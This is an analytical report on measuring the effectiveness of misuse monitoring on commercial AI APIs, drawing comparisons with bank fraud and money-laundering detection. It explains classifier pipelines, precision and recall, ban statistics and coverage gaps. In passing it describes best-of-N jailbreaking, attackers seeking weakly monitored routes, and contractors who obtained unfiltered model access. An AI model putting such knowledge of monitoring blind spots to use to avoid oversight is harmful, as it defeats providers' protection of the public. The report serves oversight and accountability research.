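# Measuring the effectiveness of misuse monitoring on commercial AI model APIs

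## How API misuse monitoring works, and how it resembles bank monitoring

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model and receive answers. The provider, the company that runs the model, sells this access mostly to businesses that build the model into their own products. Some customers, or people using their products, want the model to write malware, run scams or help with weapons. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore monitor the traffic and warn, suspend or ban accounts that break their policies. Misuse monitoring includes automated classifiers, analysis of whole accounts, and review by staff.

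Outsiders can't easily tell how well misuse monitoring works. A provider that announces 1,000 bans may have caught nearly every misuser or one in a hundred, and the 1,000 may include ten innocent customers or six hundred. Banks have had the same difficulty for decades in judging how well they detect money laundering, as have card companies with fraud. Their monitoring pipelines look much like an AI provider's. The big difference is how anyone later finds out who was guilty, and much of what a provider can measure depends on that.

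### One account, from first request to appeal

Suppose someone opens an API account and spends two weeks getting a model to help break into a hospital's network. Each request includes a key, the secret string that ties it to the account. The provider records the account, the key, the time, the model and the amount of text. It needs most of that for billing anyway.

While the model is answering, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) check the conversation. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a model family from 2026, a fast first classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the content, places the answer in a taxonomy of threats, and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also monitors internal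 activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A suspicious pattern pauses the text until a separate check clears or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier that detects a likely attempt to make malware can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's answer, and the company stops the model from responding at all only in a narrow set of cases.

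The attacker may get a full answer, a watered-down one or an error. If the provider records which one it returned, along with the classifier's output, it can later work out the exposure before action, which is how much harmful help the account received before the provider stopped it. Blocking an answer does not by itself close the account, so the attacker can rephrase and try again.

The conversation then goes into a log. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists 55 days for the Gemini API. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no content, which leaves far less data for the later steps. Retention periods also limit the measurement of detection latency, which is the time from an account's first violating request to the flag or to the enforcement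 action, whichever the provider states. If an attacker began in early March and the provider notices in mid-May, the log probably no longer contains the first requests, so the measured latency will be too short.

Deletion is also selective. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which introduced 30-day retention for the company's strongest models in June 2026, lets the company keep content longer if its automated systems have flagged it. That makes sense for investigations, but it means the older traffic still on file is mostly what the monitor already caught, which is the wrong sample for finding out what it missed.

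The provider next judges the account as a whole, because a single request often proves little. An attacker might ask how to scan a network for open ports, but so might a hospital's own administrator. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. The pattern is obvious across the requests but nearly invisible in any one of them. OpenAI may send accounts that reach defined risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Anthropic uses "hierarchical summarization", in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse by the account. It is useful to record the account's risk score over time and the day it crossed the threshold.

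Crossing the threshold produces a flag, an unconfirmed signal that the account may be misusing the service. Flags can also come from other sources. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and notices from outside the company, and Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff watch hacker forums and social media. A provider should record where each flag came from, because if the first sign of the attacker was an email from the hospital, the classifiers missed the case, whatever happened afterwards.

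A person may then review the flag. Google and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, both say their reviewers "confirm or correct" the automated classification. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, after which they can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. The reviewer's verdict is the first evidence in the record of whether the flag was right. Not every flag is reviewed, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allows for temporary limits on access while a review is under way.

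Two arrangements from 2026 shift most of this step from the provider to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a system that sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff confirm the misuse or clear the false alarm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks that show OpenAI's personnel only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more. Both designs address a real privacy problem, but the provider may never learn whether a flag was correct. It can't measure how often its flags are right unless customers report back, and a customer who is misusing the model has no reason to do so.

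Enforcement actions range from a warning to a permanent ban, and providers refer a few cases to the police. For GPT-5, OpenAI says that an organisation that repeatedly hits high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. An attacker warned on day 9 might therefore keep some access until day 16. Latency could reasonably be measured to either day, so a published figure is of little use unless the provider specifies which end point it used.

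The attacker, or an innocent customer in the same position, can appeal. Google includes an appeal link when it contacts a customer about a suspension or closure, and OpenAI reverses its action if an appeal succeeds. The dates and outcomes of appeals are the last items in the record.

### One account, many people

An API account often serves more than one person. A company that runs a tutoring app, for example, may send the requests of ten thousand students through a single account. Without further information, the provider sees these varied requests as coming from one customer.

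The usual remedy is for the customer to attach an identifier to each request for the end user who made it. The identifier is typically a hash (a one-way scrambling) of an email address or user name, so the provider can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* likewise leaves the choice to the customer, and Microsoft notes that its tool for finding abusive users relies on the user information customers send.

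Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, if an organisation doesn't send identifiers for its users, OpenAI may respond to suspicious traffic by temporarily suspending the entire organisation. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Suspending the whole tutoring company would count as one account in a tally of sanctioned accounts.

Identifiers also don't reliably track individuals. OpenAI warns that they do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so if a customer forgets to pass the same value again, one person can be counted as several. A blocked user who registers again with the tutoring app will normally get a new identifier, and OpenAI leaves it to the app to prevent that. OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a student blocked by mistake would never appear in the figures as a successful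 appeal.

The opposite problem is one person with many accounts. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful. Someone who spreads an attack over forty accounts can add forty to the ban count, or zero if each account stays under the threshold.

Stolen keys further complicate the counting of correct flags. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers. In such a case the misuse is real but the account belongs to an innocent company, so a flag is right about the traffic and wrong about the customer. A provider can count these flags as correct or incorrect, provided that it says which it does and does so consistently.

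Banks face this situation in correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another and handles payments for people it has never met, so it has to rely on the other bank's checks. AI providers rely on their customers in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* uses the banking term "know your customer" for its advice that developers have users register and log in, and ask for a credit card or ID card to reduce the risk further.

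### Four numbers from one table

In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to misusers, and its monitor flags 600 accounts. These figures assume full knowledge of who the misusers are, which no provider has.

| | Misusing | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,350 | 99,400 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

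- **Prevalence** is the share of all accounts that are misusing the service, caught or not: 200 / 100,000 = 0.2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really were misusing it: 150 / 600 = 25%.
- **Recall** is the share of misusing accounts that the monitor catches: 150 / 200 = 75%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that the monitor wrongly flags: 450 / 99,800, or about 0.45%.

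The last figure and the precision both reflect the same 450 wrongly flagged customers. The provider could truthfully say that it flags fewer than one innocent account in 200, and a critic could just as truthfully say that three in four flags are wrong.

Precision follows from the other three. With recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence p:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If misuse becomes ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, there are 20 misusing accounts. The monitor catches 15 of them and still flags about 450 innocent ones, so precision drops from 25% to about 3%. A provider whose customers are mostly vetted hospitals and banks may therefore have worse precision than one that sells to anybody with a credit card, even if both use identical software.

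The same table can be used to count requests, end users or bans instead of flagged accounts, but the results for one do not apply to the others. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The company measured this on a test set built from borderline production traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic conversations, not on the misusing accounts among its customers. Recall by account could be much higher, because an account that makes twenty violating requests can be detected on any of them. But if the attacker has found a phrasing that the classifier does not recognise, the extra requests may barely raise the chance of detection.

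A provider can fill in only part of the table from its own records. It can review the 600 flagged accounts and sort them into 150 misusing and 450 innocent accounts, as accurately as its reviewers can judge, which gives precision. It can also get a fair estimate of the false positive rate, because when misuse is rare the number of innocent accounts is close to the number of all accounts. But it can't calculate recall or prevalence without knowing about the 50 misusing accounts in the second row, which were not flagged.

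### How card companies and banks learn what they missed

Card companies get that missing number with little extra effort. When somebody pays by card, the issuing bank's model scores the payment within a fraction of a second, using details such as the amount, the merchant and the cardholder's habits. If the score is high, the bank declines the payment or asks the cardholder to confirm it. Otherwise, the payment goes through. If it was fraudulent, the cardholder eventually sees a purchase they never made on their statement and disputes it to get their money back. The bank then records the payment as fraud that the model missed.

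A bank also learns when it has blocked a legitimate payment, often within minutes, because the customer confirms the payment or calls the bank. This feedback is imperfect, since some people never read their statements and some dispute purchases they did make. But a bank can take a month's card payments, wait for the disputes to come in, and estimate what share of the fraud its model stopped.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring starts in much the same way. Software checks transactions against rules and statistical models and raises alerts. An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or opens a case, and an investigator then gathers the customer's history. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes an early version of the company's own system with a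 similar structure, in which rules and thresholds trigger automated actions and cases are queued for human review.

Money laundering monitoring stops resembling card fraud monitoring once the bank files a SAR. The launderer is the bank's own customer and is content with the service, so has no reason to complain. In many countries the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't appeal against it. That leaves the authorities as the source of feedback. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, calls direct feedback from government the best indicator of whether a SAR was useful. For cases where such feedback is limited or unavailable, it suggests substitutes, including the complexity of the investigation and whether it identified a network. These reflect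 the quality of the work to some extent, but a bank can also carry out a complex investigation of an innocent customer.

Banks lack ground truth about who is laundering money, so they count alerts, cases, and the ratio of alerts to SARs. The ratio measures how often the bank agreed with its own software, which is not the same as precision. The Wolfsberg Group describes "defensive" filing, in which banks have gradually lowered their threshold for reporting because a missing SAR can get them into trouble with the regulator. More alerts then end in SARs, so the ratio improves even though the bank is no better at detecting launderers. Similarly, an AI provider whose reviewers ban whenever they are in doubt would have a high share of "confirmed" flags without being any better at detecting misuse.

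The group has a better suggestion for the missed cases. Banks should study SARs that began outside the automated system, for instance with a referral from front-line staff, since each may be a case that the software should have caught. This finds some of the 50 but can't show how many there are, because launderers whom neither the software nor the staff noticed don't appear in any file. The group also warns that a system aiming for 100% recall is likely to be ineffective because it would produce too many alerts.

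### Which kinds of AI misuse come to light

API key theft is the form of AI misuse most like card fraud. The owner gets a bill for requests they never sent, so they have a strong reason to tell the provider. Even then, a company that sends millions of requests a day may not notice the thief's requests.

Scams, fake intimate images and harassment have victims who often complain, as card fraud does. They complain to a bank, the police or a social network, because a scam email does not normally name the model used to write it. The provider learns of the misuse only if somebody works out which model was involved and passes on the evidence while the log still exists. This puts the provider in a position closer to that of a bank monitoring for money laundering.

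Other uses draw no complaints because nobody outside knows about them yet. Someone seeking help with a pathogen has no reason to complain if the help is good, and the harm may come years later or not at all. Much of the preparation for a cyberattack also goes unreported until the attack. OpenAI has built its most elaborate monitoring for these domains, where outside confirmation is scarcest.

An AI provider with a log can read the customer's request, which gives it a large advantage over a bank. A bank sees that $9,000 moved from one account to another and has to guess why. If a customer asks a model for a working attack on a named hospital's patient records and mentions the ransom, a reviewer can conclude that the customer broke the policy without a report from the hospital. When a violation is plain from the text, a careful second reading gives the provider much of the information that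 a card company gets from a cardholder's dispute. Reviewers can also check accounts that no classifier flagged.

It does much less for dual-use work. OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. This can happen because a tester the hospital has hired to probe its network may send exactly the same requests as the attacker. The tester has a contract, but it may not appear in the log. If two reviewers both judge the account to be malicious, their agreement shows that they read the policy the same way, but they may both be wrong about the customer. Unless someone asks for the contract, "misusing" in that row of the table means only that the provider thinks the customer is misusing the API.

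## What providers publish now, and what the counts can show

Among the large providers, Anthropic comes closest to publishing a measure of its misuse monitoring. Every six months it reports the number of accounts it has banned. The series began as *Platform Security* (2025) and continued as *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Grounds that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
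| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |

For the first two periods, Anthropic gave only one reason for bans, breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) added breaches of the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use the models. Anthropic does not say whether it had just started banning people for these reasons or had already been doing so without listing them.

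Anthropic does not break down the 11.4 million bans in the July edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) by reason, or between the API and Claude.ai, its chat service. Someone banned for seeking help with a nerve agent counts the same as someone banned for opening an account from an unsupported country to edit a spreadsheet. Bans of API customers could have fallen in the half-year when the total rose nearly eightfold.

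The other providers publish less. On its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI gives figures for child-safety reports and government requests (620 for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026), but no total of banned accounts. Google lists the steps it may take against a Gemini API customer, from sending an email to closing the account, but not how often it takes them. Microsoft's Azure documentation also describes procedure without giving figures. Nobody can therefore compare the providers even on the crude measure of accounts banned.

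### Many ways to reach 11.4 million

The number of bans in a period depends on four quantities:

bans = accounts × prevalence × recall + false positives

Recall and false positives here refer to bans instead of flags. An outsider who sees only the total knows none of the four quantities.

This makes a falling count as hard to interpret as a rising one. Anthropic's bans fell 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, which may mean that fewer people were trying to misuse Claude or that a classifier had stopped working.

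The rise in 2026 has even more possible explanations. The table below gives one invented breakdown of the 1.45 million bans in late 2025, followed by four invented breakdowns of the 11.4 million. Account figures are in millions.

| | Accounts used for harm | Banned for harmful use | Banned over region or terms | Banned by mistake | Recall for harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.0 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 65% |
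| Service grows eightfold | 15.7 | 10.22 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 65% |
| Stricter rules on region and terms | 2.0 | 1.30 | 10.05 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Lower threshold for a ban | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 9.50 | 90% |
| Much better detection | 12.0 | 11.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 94% |

If the service only grew, the monitor is as good as it was before. The same is true if Anthropic became stricter about regions and terms, although it would then have ten million fewer customers. If the threshold was lowered, the monitor catches more of the harmful accounts, but five out of six people banned are innocent.

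Better detection alone can't explain the rise if the number of harmful accounts stayed at the table's starting figure of 2 million, because even a perfect monitor would ban only 2 million. For better detection to explain the whole rise, there would have to have been about 12 million harmful accounts in 2025 as well, of which Anthropic caught 11%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so better detection alone can produce an eightfold rise only if the monitor previously caught fewer than about one in eight harmful accounts. That is possible, but it would mean the earlier monitoring was very poor.

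The number of bans can also rise without any increase in the number of people misusing the API, because bans are counted per account. If a spammer who used to open five accounts a month now has a script that opens forty, harmful accounts and bans both go up eightfold.

Claude's growth probably explains part of the rise, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it. Claude certainly became more popular. A spike in usage briefly took the app to the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Other figures from the company's filings imply revenue of roughly $3.4 billion for the previous half-year, so revenue grew about fivefold. Paying accounts probably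 grew by less than that, because much of the growth came from existing customers. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Free accounts don't appear in revenue and may have multiplied faster.

The wider list of grounds doesn't fit the timing of the jump very well. Anthropic had already listed the region policy and the terms of service when it reported 1.45 million bans, so the new wording alone can't have produced the jump six months later. For those rules to explain it, Anthropic would have had to enforce them far more heavily in 2026. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) may describe a later example of such enforcement. It covers complaints from Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended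 their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the article dates from October, after the period in question.

The grounds for banning users are still widening. Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic's new usage policy targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. The next total may therefore count these people together with those who used Claude to write malware.

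Appeals do not settle how many of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes either, since people appealed only 398,000 times in the half-year. In October, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, took the figures to mean that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand people wrongly than let one violator go. That may be right, since the lower-threshold row of the table describes such a company. But the same total would equally support an admirer's claim that Anthropic is vigilant.

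A breakdown by reason would show whether the rise in bans came from rules about regions and terms. It would help less in telling better detection from a lower threshold, because Anthropic would record the bans as harmful use in both cases. To tell those two apart, somebody would have to check a sample of the banned accounts.

### Counting money instead of accounts

Anthropic has also published a figure that gives large customers more weight: the share of its revenue that came from customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. In an amended filing on November 2, the company put that share at 5% to 7% for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

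A count of bans includes each banned customer once, however much that customer spends. Based on Sacra's figures, about 11,900 large customers spent an average of $2.2 million each over twelve months, while some 40 million smaller ones spent about $230 each. One large customer therefore brings in as much revenue as about 9,500 small ones. A provider that banned millions of small accounts but hesitated to ban large ones would have a high total and might leave most of the misuse in place.

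Anthropic has a financial reason to hesitate, because stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth, as it warned investors in the same filing. The warning suggests that at least some of the customers it had identified were still paying. The revenue share is therefore the more informative of its two figures, since it gives some idea of how much business is connected to the violations.

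The figure still covers only the violations Anthropic found, so it can't show how much the company missed. It also combines harmful use with breaches of commercial terms, and it includes all of a violating customer's spending. If one employee of a large bank wrote phishing emails with Claude, the bank's entire bill might count as revenue from a violating customer.

Ban counts alone have some uses. If bans suddenly fell to almost nothing, a provider's staff should check for a broken classifier, which is a likely cause. If the provider also published its number of accounts, readers could divide bans by accounts to get the maximum share of accounts belonging to misusers it caught. With 11.4 million bans and a hypothetical 200 million accounts, that maximum would be 5.7%. The calculation would not limit the share belonging to misusers the provider missed.

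### What the banks say about volume

Banks have used volume measures for much longer than AI providers. They track alerts, cases, the ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports, and how many known money laundering patterns their rules cover. The Wolfsberg Group objects that all of these measure how much information a bank produces, not whether that information is useful.

The number of reports has grown substantially worldwide. The group argues that no reliable evidence shows a proportionate increase in highly useful information for the authorities or a material reduction in money laundering. More reports can even do harm, because the authorities can receive more than they can analyse, and useful reports then wait in the same queue as low-value ones.

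The group's members are banks, which pay staff to write the reports and would like to file fewer, so their claim that the extra reports achieved little calls for some caution. But the argument about measurement doesn't depend on their motives, because defensive filing can raise the number of reports as much as better detection can.

Counting the kinds of harm an AI provider monitors is much like counting the money-laundering patterns a bank covers. The Wolfsberg Group describes banks that keep adding rules for theoretical warning signs across all their customers and products, even when their own data show that the rules lead to few or no cases. An AI provider can similarly announce classifiers for twenty kinds of harm, but the number of classifiers is not evidence that any of them catches much misuse.

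A count of bans is better than a count of suspicious activity reports in one respect, because a ban cuts off the account immediately, while a report has no effect until an official acts on it. Each correct ban therefore does some good, but how much depends on what the account's owner had already obtained and whether they open another account.

### What case studies add

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, which describe operations that the companies have shut down. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven. One, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", involved an API customer and a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and it shows how much detail a ban count leaves out.

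The operation very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating service. A man who clicked on one reached a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent him to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT, along with automated software running on the API, kept the conversation going and handed him over to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". They also used the models for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and writing daily reports with estimates of how much money they could extract from each victim.

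A provider or a bank can learn what such an operation looks like from this. The API traffic on its own might resemble that of any company with a chatbot. It looks much more suspicious alongside the ChatGPT accounts, where someone asks for a daily list of victims. A monitor that never connects the two could easily classify the API customer as harmless.

Case studies also contain details that outsiders can check. In another operation in the same report, "False Witness", scammers posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have issued public warnings about the scam. These warnings are better evidence that a ban was justified than anything in Anthropic's totals, because they come from organisations that saw the scam's effects.

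The damage an operation did is much harder to establish. OpenAI believes that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into the models, and it says it could not independently verify their claims. The scammers may have exaggerated to their bosses. In the influence operations, some AI-written posts attracted tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch attracted almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to factors such as the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The amount of text a model produced is therefore a poor guide to the effect that text had.

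A successful refusal or ban may also leave the operation running. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI could fairly count a refusal and a ban in this case, even though the campaign apparently took place.

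A more basic problem with using the case studies to measure a monitor is that OpenAI chose them. All seven cover operations that it found and was presumably willing to describe. A few people in the Cambodian network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. They are easier to find than more careful users, so the cases a provider finds probably make misusers look more careless than they are. A provider could also publish seven good examples whether it caught 5% of the scams on its service or 95%.

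OpenAI also doesn't state how many ChatGPT accounts were in the Date Bait cluster, when the first one began, or whether a classifier, an investigator or an outside tip led to the discovery. A case study that included these three facts would at least be a data point about how the monitoring performed.

### The European Union's templates

European law already requires online services to report several of the figures that are missing from the ban counts. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish reports on how they moderate content. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires those reports to use common, machine-readable templates so that anyone can compare companies.

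According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the first reports under the new rules were due at the end of February 2026. Companies must break down their figures by type of content, EU country and month. The reports must cover orders from national authorities, notices from users, the resulting actions and how long these took, and complaints. For moderation that companies start on their own initiative, the template also separates actions by how the problem was detected and by the type of action, such as removing a post or closing an account. It also covers the accuracy of automated tools, including their error rates.

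Such a table would be a big improvement for an AI provider's API, because it would show how many enforcement actions began with a classifier and how many with an outside complaint, and would separate warnings from bans. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes its API among the services it lists. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots known as GPTs, the company's developer forum, and the video generator Sora 1. The report therefore covers a developer's abusive forum post but not a scam the same developer runs through the API.

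Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower, covering only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers subject to the law. Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. This is a fair complaint, because the templates suit companies that host posts and take them down. A chat with an AI model often produces no public post to remove, and any harm lies in what the user does with the answer.

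The law puts further duties on very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120.4 million for ChatGPT search (Williams and Meijer, 2026, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*), and in April 2026 the Commission was assessing whether the stricter rules should apply. Anthropic puts its EU figure well below the threshold. Stricter rules for ChatGPT search would not by themselves extend to OpenAI's API.

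Even for the services they cover, the figures need careful reading. OpenAI explains that it records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. If it hides a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. These are defensible choices in a template that wasn't made for them, but a company that chose differently would report different totals for the same work.

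The median times are harder to interpret. OpenAI calculates the median for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports with a median of 1 hour and another has 10 reports with a median of 99 hours. The published figure for the category would be 50 hours, although the company dealt with about half of all the reports within an hour. If the larger subcategory were the slow one, the published figure would be too low. For notices, the time runs from the complaint, so a scam could continue for a year before anyone complained and still be recorded as handled in 30 minutes.

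Error rates would be the most valuable part of the template for judging a monitor. OpenAI's report for 2024, written before the common templates applied, had a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but it contained no error rate. In it, OpenAI described how experts review the work of human moderators and mentioned that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score between 0 and 1 that summarises how precise a classifier remains as it flags more of the content it should catch. A 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.28, which would still leave a bad classifier, or from 0.5 to 0.71, which might make it usable. Neither score measures how often OpenAI wrongly closed an account.

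Social media companies' experience suggests that a common template is only a start. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first harmonised reports of the eight largest platforms in the EU with 630 million records that the platforms had sent to a public EU database, one for each moderation decision that affected a user. All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data. X took a median of 30.9 days to submit its records, which it must do "without undue delay". YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

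The study could find such contradictions because it had two records of the same activity to compare, as well as population statistics. Outsiders have nothing similar to check Anthropic's ban total against, so they could not tell if the company had counted some accounts twice.

Outsiders can also test how a provider responds to reports. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They got ChatGPT to produce harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders, then sent OpenAI 20 reports about the answers. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and involved a consumer product, and OpenAI may have read reports that it didn't answer. But it shows why a count of notices is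 hard to interpret, since people who get no reply may stop sending them.

### How much traffic the monitoring can see

All the measures so far take for granted that the provider is looking at the traffic. Often it can see only part of it. The simplest way to express this is a coverage ratio:

coverage = traffic that the monitoring can see / all traffic to the provider's models

Coverage matters because a provider normally estimates recall on the traffic it can see. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misusing accounts there. If misusers are spread evenly, it catches 72% of them overall. If half of them are in the unmonitored 20%, it catches only 45%. The uneven case is more realistic for skilled attackers, who have good reason to look for the route with the weakest monitoring.

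Zero-data-retention contracts create one gap in monitoring coverage. Classifiers can still block answers to customers with these contracts, but the provider can't review their requests later. If it discovers a new kind of attack, it can search for earlier examples only in its other customers' logs. A provider therefore needs at least two coverage ratios, one for blocking and one for later review.

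Resale through cloud platforms creates another gap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo notes, so a customer can use Claude without opening an account with Anthropic. Monitoring may differ between routes. Anthropic says, for instance, that it checks for known child-abuse images on its "first-party" services, meaning the ones it operates itself. It doesn't say whether the 11.4 million includes customers whom a cloud company cut off for misusing Claude. If it doesn't, a shift of customers to cloud platforms would lower Anthropic's count even if misuse stayed the same.

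A hypothetical provider handles a billion requests a month, of which 700 million come through its own API with normal logging, 100 million under zero-data-retention contracts, and 200 million through cloud resellers that do their own monitoring. Its classifiers scan 80% of the requests, but its investigators can review only 70% later. If the provider announced that "we monitor all API traffic", the claim might be true of its own API and still leave out a fifth of the requests to its models.

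A different gap arises when a customer has many end users, because the provider can see every request without knowing who sent it. Resale makes this worse. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings, points out that Anthropic shares the task of identifying users with the cloud platforms that sell its models. The share of requests that carry an end-user identifier would be useful to report alongside the coverage ratio.

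The choice of unit also greatly affects measured coverage. If Anthropic's monitoring covered all of its 40 million smaller customers and none of its 11,900 large ones, coverage would be 99.97% by number of customers and 26% by revenue. Both figures are correct, but the revenue figure is much closer to the share of use that is monitored. The amount of text the models process would be an even better unit, because prices differ between models and contracts.

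A provider can also have a gap that it doesn't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company uses contractors, hired through vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use switched off, for this traffic, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging that would have brought suspicious conversations to a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

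These people were contractors, not API customers, but any monitoring system could fail in the same way. Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts, which it would not have had under a zero-data-retention contract. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 overlooked.

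On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks, they had access to that model without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery of the eleven-month gap that other similar problems were more likely to exist. In its previous risk report, in February 2026, the company had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. If it had calculated a coverage ratio from its monitoring records that month, it would have left the contractors' conversations out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the result could have been 100%. Catching such an omission requires a total from another source, such as the records of the servers that run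 the models.

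## How many flagged and banned accounts were really misusing the service

Every ban total includes both correct and mistaken bans. Precision is the share of bans that were correct. It can be very low even when the monitor is good, because misusers are rare.

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its monitor flags 90% of misusers' accounts (its recall) and 0.1% of innocent accounts (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 90 misusers' accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Precision is 90 / 1,090, or about 8%, which means that about 11 of every 12 flagged accounts belong to innocent customers.

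Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f, gives

correct flags / wrong flags = p / (1 − p) × r / f

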